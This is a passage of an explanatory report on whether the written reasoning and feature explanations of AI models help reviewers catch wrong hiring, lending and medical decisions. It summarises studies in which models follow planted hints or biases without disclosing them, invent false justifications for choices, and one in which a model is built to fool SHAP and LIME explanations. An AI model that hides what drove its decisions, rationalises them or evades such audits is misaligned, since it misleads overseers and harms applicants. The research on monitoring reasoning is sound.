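2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, the case counts as influenced.
4. For each influenced case, another model (Claude Sonnet 4) reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

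The reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the hint influenced the answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Neither a model's size nor the length of its traces predicted its disclosure rate, so reviewers can't infer fuller disclosure from a longer trace.

The type of hint mattered a great deal. The middle column below gives an invented counterpart from hiring for each type.

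| Hint in the test | Possible counterpart in screening | Disclosed when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | The system rejected the same applicant last year | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | A manager's comment in the file | 53.9% |
| A data tag contains the answer | A leftover status code in the applicant's record | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | A note on how the employer will check the model's decisions | 77.7% |
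| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | Medical information that the employer should not have | 79.4% |

The low rate in the first row matters for appeals. If an employer reruns a contested application with the old rejection still in the file, the model may repeat the rejection and write new reasons for it.

The disclosure rate for the professor's hint depends on what counts as disclosure. It was 53.9% under the first method but 97.3% under a second, which mostly looked for telltale phrases. Nearly all the traces probably mentioned the professor, but many then seem to have presented the answer as the result of independent argument. A trace could also mention a manager's comment and then present the decision as independently reasoned, so a reviewer who sees the comment mentioned still won't know how much it affected the decision.

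The measured rates also depend on the details of the experiment. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed. Some answers may also have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. An employer could not rely on 75% as R1's disclosure rate for job applications. The tests show that undisclosed influence is common and that its frequency varies with the model and the kind of influence.

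### Newer models and harder tasks

OpenAI ran a more elaborate version of this test on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In some of these tests, a second model judges whether a planted change influenced Astra's answer. The second model is given only the reasoning trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score depends on how well it detects real influences and avoids false positives.

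Astra's traces were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, some of them nearly or completely empty. The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote longer traces. One exception was a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers while the trace contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to those questions mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. A reviewer who has both the trace and the final answer should therefore read both, even though the trace is usually more revealing.

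Traces remain useful despite this decline. In the tests on Astra, a monitor that could read the trace did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise describes reading the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

The case for relying on a trace is strongest when the model cannot do the task without one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) cites research by Scott Emmons and colleagues that distinguishes reasoning as computation from reasoning as rationalisation. If a problem is complex enough, the model has to work it out in writing, and a reader can follow the steps. OpenAI's tests on Astra are consistent with this, since the model did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required.

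Some parts of screening may be like this. Suppose an applicant has held seven jobs with overlapping dates, and the employer wants to know how many years she spent in planning. The model may need to write out the dates and add them up, and if it misreads one, the mistake will probably be in the trace. But it can form an unfavourable impression of a name or a writing style without writing anything down. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs a trace to reach its answer, the trace may not contain everything it used. The trace is more likely to expose errors of calculation and reading than to expose preferences. Most decisions on a single CV are also probably easy enough for a current model to make without a trace.

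### Undisclosed reasons in hiring and lending

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for undisclosed influences in hiring, lending and university admissions decisions. They had a language model read sample applications and propose factors that might matter, then ran paired tests like those in Section 3 on seven models from 2025. A factor counted as an undisclosed influence if it shifted a model's decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

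Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. A reviewer with only the rejected file would have seen a sensible argument about debt and had no reason to think of religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the religious affiliation changed. Some of those decisions may have flipped by chance, so the rate among decisions that religion did change could be higher.

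In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without saying so, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks had found the same biases by hand. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that other features of the applications could affect the apparent direction of these biases. The models also reacted to many factors they did cite, such as international experience and how near the applicant lived. The method discards factors that are often cited in the reasoning, so it can't show what share of all influences goes undisclosed.

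Models also differ in how often their responses mention sensitive factors. One race-related factor appeared in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's, sometimes with a statement that it was irrelevant. These mentions make Grok's decisions easier to question, though a statement that race is irrelevant doesn't prove that it had no effect. Training a model to reason did not clearly reduce undisclosed biases. On loans, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many as a comparable model without that training.

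Sometimes the stated reason is false. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified résumés and allowed them to decline to choose. Some models chose anyway. The researchers found justifications in which the model acknowledged that the candidates were equal and then cited something untrue, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. They do not report how often this happened. A reviewer who has both résumés can catch such a falsehood, but nothing in the file would show that the model had left religion out of its stated reasons.

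*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning from a different kind of task, in which six models judged moral situations from pictures and text. Here too, models left things out. Omissions were the most frequent error, ahead of contradictions and invented details, and readers found them the hardest to notice. The term covers any missing premise or step, not only a concealed cause. A trace might go from "fourteen months unexplained" to "reject" without considering why a gap matters for warehouse planning. The reviewer can spot that omission by asking what premises the conclusion needs.

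### Preferences for applications by particular AI models

Many applicants now use AI to write their applications, and a screening model's decision can depend on which model they used. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés. After controlling for quality, they found that major models preferred their own version to the human one, with a bias of 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

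*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) compared applicants who all used AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, they scored those by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below. The differences shrank considerably but did not vanish when the evaluators also had the CVs. In the worst combination, in which the stronger candidates used Llama and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, the choice of writing model pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half.

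Neither set of results shows whether an evaluator's written reasons would reveal the preference. Xu and colleagues' figures show which résumés the models favoured. Pagan and colleagues kept only the score from each response, so they did not check the reasons.

Even a perfectly faithful reason might not alert the reviewer. Pagan and colleagues could explain nearly all of the preference by measurable features of the writing, chiefly how closely the letter's content matched the job advertisement and, to a much lesser extent, its readability. An evaluator could truthfully write that the applicant's letter "addresses the advertised requirements less directly". That sounds like a judgment about the applicant, but it may reflect the software she used. A reviewer who suspects this can have the model score the CV without the letter and see whether the decision changes.

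### What the reviewer may infer

A bad reason in the text is strong evidence that something went wrong. The reason may misstate the file, as when the model counts six years in planning as six months. It may apply a standard the employer never set, such as the top-tenth rule in the warehouse trace. Or it may rely on something the employer is not allowed to consider, such as the applicant's sex. In each case the reviewer has good grounds to overrule the rejection, unless the file supports it without the bad reason. For example, the applicant in Section 3 who lacks the required licence may still have to be turned down, though the employer then has a problem with its model that goes beyond her case.

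A text without a bad reason is much weaker evidence that the decision was sound. Let *p* be the probability that an improper factor influenced the decision, before the reviewer reads anything, and let *m* be the probability that the text mentions the factor if it did. If the text never mentions the factor when it played no part, then the probability that it operated, given that the text is silent, is

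*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

Suppose the factor operates in 10% of cases and the text mentions it in 30% of those. Among 1,000 decisions, it operates in 100 and the text mentions it in 30. The other 970 texts don't mention the factor, but it operated in 70 of those decisions. If a text doesn't mention the factor, the probability that it operated therefore falls from 10% to about 7%.

| Factor operates in | Mentioned in 10% of those cases | In 30% | In 70% | In 90% |
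|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of decisions | 9.1% | 7.2% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| 30% of decisions | 27.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 4.1% |

*The probability that the factor operated although the text does not mention it.*

The absence of a factor from the model's written reasoning is reassuring only towards the right of the table. The 70% column is close to the average for reasoning in Young's test, and the 30% column is close to the rate for final answers. For sensitive factors such as religion, the left-hand columns may be more accurate. A reviewer usually doesn't know the rate for her employer's model, so she can't tell which column applies.

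A mention is far more informative. Suppose the text wrongly cites the factor in 1% of the decisions where it played no part. The same 1,000 decisions would then include 30 true mentions and 9 false ones, so a mention raises the probability that the factor played a part from 10% to 77%. The reviewer can often settle the remaining doubt by removing the factor from the file and rerunning the model, as in Section 3.

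The employer can learn more by searching all the traces at once. If the factor affected 10% of the logistics company's 2,000 rejections and the traces mentioned it in 30% of those, a search would find about 60 mentions. Finding none would be strong evidence that the factor did not affect that many rejections. But if the model never mentions the factor, a search would find nothing however often the model discriminated.

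A reviewer can still uphold a rejection after reading an unobjectionable rationale, provided she has checked the stated reason against the CV and the job advertisement. If the applicant lacks a qualification the employer requires, that fact would support the rejection even if the model had written nothing.

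## Whether reading the reasoning helps reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can check the claims in a model's rationale against the file, but the rationale can also tempt her to skip the file. In most experiments, people who read a model's reasons followed its recommendations more often, including the wrong ones. Reading the reasons improved decisions in a few experiments, mostly where readers could test them against the material in front of them or what they already knew. Even in the most favourable of these experiments, readers corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

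### Rejections that come with a reason

The experiment that most resembles job screening took place at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that supports social enterprises. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 real entries for the programme's 2024 challenge on health equity. Of these people, 72 were staff, judges or affiliates of the programme, and most of the other 156 were business students. They passed or failed each entry on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and two called for judgment, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

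GPT-4 had already assessed each entry, writing a rationale of about 200 words and giving a percentage score for each criterion. The researchers set a pass mark of 75% so that more than half of the entries would fail, and GPT-4 recommended that 20 pass and 28 fail. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendations, recommendations alone, or recommendations with rationales. In all three, screeners could read the full entry.

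The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's, according to this early version of the paper. Screeners in the first column never saw GPT-4's recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |

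The recommendation alone influenced screeners far more than adding a rationale did. A rationale made no difference when GPT-4 favoured an entry, but it made screeners more willing to reject an entry that GPT-4 had failed. They overruled about 40% of fail recommendations without a rationale and about 35% with one. The increase in agreement came from the criteria that called for judgment, on which screeners with rationales followed GPT-4's fail recommendations 12 percentage points more often than screeners without. The two groups did not differ significantly on the factual criteria.

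Time pressure probably contributed. A countdown gave screeners two and a half minutes per entry, and they took about as long with rationales as without. A 200-word rationale takes most of a minute to read at normal speed, so screeners who read one had that much less time for the entry.

Losing five overrides in a hundred would be harmless if all five were mistakes. To check, the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with in-depth expert assessments, but versions of the paper differ on this comparison. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. Screeners who saw rationales did no better than those who saw only recommendations, and the rationales may have led them to reject more unconventional entries with high potential.

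The newest abstract, for a November 2026 talk listed on TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* page, is more negative. It reports better decisions only with the bare recommendations. It also reports that rationales substantially increased false negatives, which Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes as ideas that screeners rejected although the experts believed they should have advanced. If the abstract is comparing both groups with people working alone, as its wording suggests, it withdraws half of the 2025 finding. It does not report how many good entries were rejected because of the rationales. It attributes the harm to rationales suppressing useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

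The versions also report the overall effect of AI differently. The 2025 paper reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. Ethical Psychology (2025), a blog that reposted an earlier abstract, gives the increase as 19 percentage points, which matches the rise from 54% to 73% in the table.

Bare recommendations may have helped partly by making people stricter. The rates in the table imply that screeners failed about 31% of the entries when working alone and about 40% when given bare recommendations. The programme's staff normally fail about half. The organisers might have gained some of this benefit by asking for stricter screening. Bare recommendations can therefore improve decisions without making anyone better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes.

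*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. The researchers gave 320 people a table of facts about a person and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the prediction (*p* = 0.03), but had no significant effect on how often they were right (*p* = 0.44). People relied more on GPT-4o when it gave explanations, whether its prediction was right or wrong, even though they learned after every answer whether they had been correct. Reviewers of job applications almost never get that feedback.

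Overall accuracy can hide what such a change does to a reviewer's work. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. Suppose explanations lead people to follow five more of every hundred predictions, right and wrong alike. Their accuracy then changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points.

Reviewers who read the model's explanations become slightly more accurate without learning anything from them, while the share of the model's errors they catch falls by five percentage points. An employer who measured only accuracy would think the explanations had helped.

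### Traces, summaries and arguments for both sides

A reviewer may get a raw trace, a summary or a justification written afterwards, and these could have different effects. Palod and colleagues compared them in the experiment introduced in Section 1, with five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. They earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

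The paper reports each group's accuracy and its recall, which is the share of right answers that the group accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Therefore

share of wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − recall.

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9, or about 47%. The table shows this result and the sensitivity *d*′, from the formula in Section 1, for every group.

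| What readers saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 39% | 53.8% | 0.2 |
| Raw trace | 45% | 24% | 60.4% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 35% | 56.2% | 0.3 |
| Justification written afterwards | 42% | 25% | 58.3% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 60.4% | 0.5 |

(The paper also gives the shares directly in another table, where they differ from these by up to about one percentage point.)

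The results don't fully support the abstract's description of traces and after-the-fact justifications as "persuasive but not informative". Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.4% with the trace, as much as it did with arguments for both sides. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the trace.

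But the trace helped readers only with right answers. They rejected many fewer of these, and rejected wrong answers about as often as before. This is useful to a student deciding whether to believe a chatbot, but for a reviewer whose job is to find wrong decisions, it only reduces needless reversals. Arguments for and against the answer were the only text that clearly raised the share of wrong answers rejected in this sample, and readers who saw them also rejected fewer right answers than readers without an explanation.

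However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point advantage of two-sided arguments over no explanation has a standard error of about seven points. Chance could easily have produced both that advantage and the trace's effect on accuracy.

Which text is preferable also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose these rates applied to the logistics company's 2,000 rejections, 200 of them wrong. Reviewers with the trace would rescue about 90 wrongly rejected applicants and reverse about 430 correct rejections. Reviewers with arguments for both sides would rescue about 106 and reverse about 580. The extra 16 rescues would therefore come with about 150 more needless interviews. If the company thought a rescue was worth three needless interviews, it would prefer the trace to the two-sided arguments, but it would do better still to leave all the rejections alone. Real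 reviewers would presumably be more cautious if they knew that the model was right 90% of the time, and they can usually read a CV more easily than a high-school graduate can solve these problems. Still, a higher catch rate alone doesn't show that two-sided arguments are worth having.

### Which flaws readers notice

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers' ratings of helpfulness would have misled an employer choosing which kind of explanation to give reviewers. Readers said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it, and said the same of R1's own trace only 56.5% of the time. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. Confusing traces may have accompanied wrong answers more often, so dissatisfied readers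 may have been right to be suspicious.

Park and colleagues planted flaws in a model's reasoning to find out which ones people notice. They started with sound reasoning by GPT-4V about moral situations, each shown in a picture and a short text, and made versions with a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 readers saw one version and had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

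Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 15.5% of the texts without a planted flaw, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms. Sensitivity (d′), which accounts for false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for omissions. Readers were also told in the question to look for errors, which a reviewer with a long queue may not do.

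Omissions barely changed how much readers agreed with the verdict. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.21 for the sound texts, 4.00 for those with an omission and 3.38 for those with an invented detail. Readers who agreed more with the verdict were also somewhat less likely to report a flaw. This is only a correlation, and noticing a flaw may have caused readers to disagree. Still, reviewers who already share the model's doubts about an applicant may be less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning.

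Confident phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that" also reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. A reader with an even chance of reporting an error after a neutral text would have about a 38% chance after a confident one. Confident wording did not noticeably change readers' ratings of agreement or trust, so the ratings did not reflect the drop in error reporting. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues also found some indication that their more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

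A model can give flawed reasoning for a correct decision, so a reviewer who notices the flaw has not necessarily caught a wrong decision. Park and colleagues' results therefore show how carefully people read, which is only part of what determines how often they catch wrong decisions.

### Where reasons improved decisions

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 80 people saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and then gave their own. The researchers chose the questions so that six of ChatGPT-5's answers were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 people saw either the answers alone or the answers with one kind of additional information.

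| Shown with ChatGPT-5's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. They were the only group more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. Unlike the readers in most of the other experiments, they both followed more right answers and corrected more wrong ones.

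Most of the improvement still came from people following right answers. Accuracy was 24 points higher with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with its answers alone. 60% of the answers were right, and the explanations increased the share of these that people followed by 26.7 points, which accounts for 16 of the 24 points. The other 8 came from people correcting wrong answers. But the experiment may understate how many errors people noticed, because they had to choose the right option from several to correct an answer, whereas a reviewer who realises that a rejection is wrong has only one alternative.

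Explanations brought no such benefit when Cohen and colleagues turned to visual puzzles, in which people work out which panel completes a pattern of shapes. Twenty people without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Four groups of 20 with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no kind of additional information made a significant difference. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the probability of each option, but the differences between the groups in errors corrected fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

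A smaller study of the same kind of puzzle separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. The 27 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the image. They could change their answers at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed almost level when they saw the answer but rose significantly after the explanation. This is unfortunate for reviewers, because people who feel surer of a decision have less reason to look at it again.

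Medical studies suggest that the reader's training makes a difference. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, ranging from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool. A language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Both were the largest effects of any kind of support in the study.

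If those figures are percentage points, laypeople gain on average only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21/(13 + 21)). Many tools exceed that. If the AI is right 90% of the time, laypeople would gain nearly 10 points overall, but they would do 21 points worse on the remaining 10% of cases, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

Physicians kept their accuracy even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students, who had clinical knowledge but less experience, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers may treat the explanation itself as evidence. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that explanations did experienced physicians little harm, not that they helped physicians catch more errors.

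There is some evidence that explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations accompanied them. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it gives equal weight to finding melanomas and ruling them out. The improvement was statistically significant but uneven. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

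### Whether it helps that readers can check the reasons

These results would make sense if explanations mainly helped readers who can check them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Vasconcelos gives an argument for this. In an earlier experiment on reading comprehension, people could check an AI's work by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both methods were equally hard, so people accepted the AI's decision. Vasconcelos expects people to engage more with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

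Cohen and colleagues' results fit this account. An LSAT question contains all the premises, and a reader can check one step of an argument against them more easily than she can solve the question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, she has to turn the words back into shapes and compare them with the pattern, which may be about as hard as solving the puzzle. The physicians could likewise check the AI's reasoning against what they knew about skin disease.

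The MIT Solve experiment provides a further test, because the same screeners applied both factual criteria and criteria that called for judgment. They could check in the entry whether a product had reached the prototype stage, but deciding whether the entry deserved an outside reviewer's time required more judgment. As the account predicts, rationales made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4 only on the judgment criteria. When GPT-4 failed an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked around the screen more were also more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale. They may have found errors because they looked harder, or looked harder because they already disagreed and wanted support.

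Other results are hard to reconcile with the account. Experts on the MIT Solve programme should have been better than students at judging GPT-4's reasons, but rationales influenced both groups about equally. Human experts' explanations of LSAT questions should have been about as easy to check as ChatGPT-5's, but people who read the human explanations were far less accurate than those who read ChatGPT-5's. Something else about ChatGPT-5's explanations, perhaps their clarity or detail, must have contributed.

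Palod and colleagues also asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. Those who said they knew the answer had the least need for an explanation, though they were best able to check one. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly without an explanation and 63.6% with the trace. People who thought they could solve the problem given more time improved from 47.4% without an explanation to 61.7% with the trace and 64.0% with arguments for both sides. These results are compatible with the account, since explanations may be most useful to people who can follow a solution but not yet produce one. But people who said they could not solve the problem also improved, from 46.7% to 58.9% with the trace. They may have been able to check single steps, or they may have noticed other signs of a bad answer, such as a trace that kept changing direction. With only 25 people in each group, these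 differences are tentative.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reader's ability to check. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than the ChatGPT-5 used in the LSAT study, so the LSAT explanations may have been better. Physicians differ from laypeople in many ways besides being able to check a diagnosis. A cleaner experiment would show all reviewers the same decisions and rationales, but give only some of them the documents needed to check them.

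People may also fail to check a reason even when they can. In the skin study, physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view were noticeably more likely to defer to it than physicians with the same training who answered first, and explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. The heart-sound experiment in Section 4 found no benefit from making people answer first, so the order may matter more in some tasks than in others.

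For the warehouse application, the account suggests that the rationales worth reading are those the reviewer can check. She can check "The candidate lacks recent practice with the planning software in the advertisement" against the CV within a minute. If the CV mentions a course in that software last spring, she has caught an error that she might have missed without the rationale. She can't check "The application is less convincing overall than those of other candidates" without reading the other applications. Otherwise she can only agree or disagree with it, and the MIT Solve results suggest that she will tend to agree. As Section 5 showed, even a reason that passes the check may not be what drove the decision.

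### When the reviewer is another model

Some organisations have a second model review the first one's work, because people can't keep up with the volume. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a detailed trace can make the reviewing model less gullible.

The researchers had five language models audit restaurant recommendations. In each of 19 tasks, a user wanted a restaurant that met several criteria, such as good food and a low price, and an assistant recommended one that either met them all or broke exactly one. The auditing model also saw extracts from customer reviews. If a criterion was broken, one of the extracts revealed it. The researchers varied the trace of the assistant's reasoning, giving the auditing model either no trace, a four-step summary, a check of each criterion in turn, or a longer version that specifically claimed to have verified the broken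 criterion. They produced these traces from templates, so the traces were not a real model's chain of thought.

The auditing models caught nearly every error, 99.3% when given no trace and 100% when given the most detailed one. They also correctly named the violated criterion in 98% of these cases. But more detailed traces made them reject more correct recommendations. Across the five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%. The most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations at the lowest level of detail and 96% at the highest. In the terms of Section 1, its criterion for rejecting had shifted, so it rejected recommendations on less evidence of a problem.

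The way the researchers presented the evidence was part of the cause. In half of the trials, the extracts were not labelled with the restaurant's name. A detailed trace contains many claims, and the auditing models often could not match the extracts to them. The models gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrongful rejections in these trials. Adding the restaurant's name to each extract eliminated that reason and greatly reduced wrongful rejections, but some models still became more suspicious as the traces grew longer.

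The effect occurred mainly in the three open-weight models, while two Claude models barely changed. An employer therefore can't assume that two models will review the same files in the same way. If the logistics company had a model audit its 1,800 correct rejections, a false override rate of 58% would send 1,044 of them back for reconsideration. A rate of 96% would send back 1,728, and the audit would then save human reviewers almost no work.

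The near-perfect catch rate also covers only errors whose evidence was on the screen. A model auditing the warehouse rejection could detect that the rationale wrongly describes the applicant as having no software experience, because the CV lists some. But it could not detect an undisclosed influence, such as the applicant's religion. The company would still need the paired tests in Section 3 for that.

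## Feature explanations and readings of a model's internals

A model's written reasoning can leave out factors that drove its decision. Feature explanations and interpretability outputs come from measurements of the model, so they could in principle reveal those factors. But the evidence that feature explanations help people catch errors is weak, and the main users of interpretability outputs have so far been specialists who audit whole systems.

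### How importance scores work

Suppose the warehouse model gives a typical applicant 50 points out of 100. The applicant from Section 1 gets 41, and the pass mark is 55. She differs from the typical applicant in three ways: she has more planning experience, has a fourteen-month gap, and has used only an older version of the software. Feature importance scores divide the nine-point difference among these three differences.

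To calculate the scores, software runs the model on versions of her application in which some features keep their real values and others take typical ones. Suppose her planning experience adds six points whatever else is in the file. The effects of the gap and the software depend on each other:

| Employment gap | Software experience | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current version | 56 |
| Fourteen months | Current version | 46 |
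| None | Older version | 55 |
| Fourteen months | Older version | 41 |

The gap costs 10 points if her software experience is current and 14 if it is not. The older software costs 1 point without the gap and 5 with it. A widely used method called SHAP averages these effects over every order in which the features could change. The gap therefore gets −12, the software −3 and the planning experience +6, which add up correctly:

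50 + 6 − 12 − 3 = 41.

The explanation in Section 1 included the line "Employment gap: −12", but without the gap the applicant would have scored 55 instead of 41 and passed. The −12 is the average of the gap's effect on her score, which is −14, and its effect on the score of an applicant whose software experience is up to date. A reviewer who added 12 to 41 would get 53 and might wrongly conclude that she would have failed even without the gap. To find out whether the gap decided the case, the reviewer has to rerun the file without it.

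The scores also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared her only with people who had been out of work for fourteen months, the gap would score zero, even though the model had not changed. The number of combinations of features doubles with each added feature, to over a million for 20 features, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap. SmoothGrad, one method for making them, calculates how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, then averages the results over several slightly noisy copies of the image. The heatmap shows a radiologist which areas the model was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. A bright patch over the left lung could mean the model detected fluid, a tumour or a hospital's label on the film.

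### Whether feature explanations help reviewers catch errors

In an influential 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect people from a bad model. Hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays, sometimes with the help of an AI model's predictions. The researchers had biased some of the models, for instance to rely on the patient's age. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. A heatmap over an irrelevant part of the X-ray should have been a warning, but to recognize it, a clinician has to study the heatmap and know what a sensible one would look like.

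A company could also build a model whose explanations hide what it relies on. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to do this for SHAP and for LIME, whose formal limits Section 3 covered. Both methods run the model on altered copies of a case, and these copies are often unrealistic, such as an applicant with thirty years' experience who left school last year. They trained a classifier to recognise such copies, then built a model that discriminated by race on real cases but relied on a harmless feature whenever the classifier detected a copy. The explanations pointed to the harmless feature. Few employers would go to this trouble, but an employer who judges a vendor's model by the vendor's own explanations can't rule it out. The paired tests in Section 3 are harder to evade, because both files in a pair can look like real applications.

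When nobody has sabotaged the model, reviewers seem to benefit mostly from its prediction rather than from the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and their satisfaction is weak evidence of how many errors they would catch.

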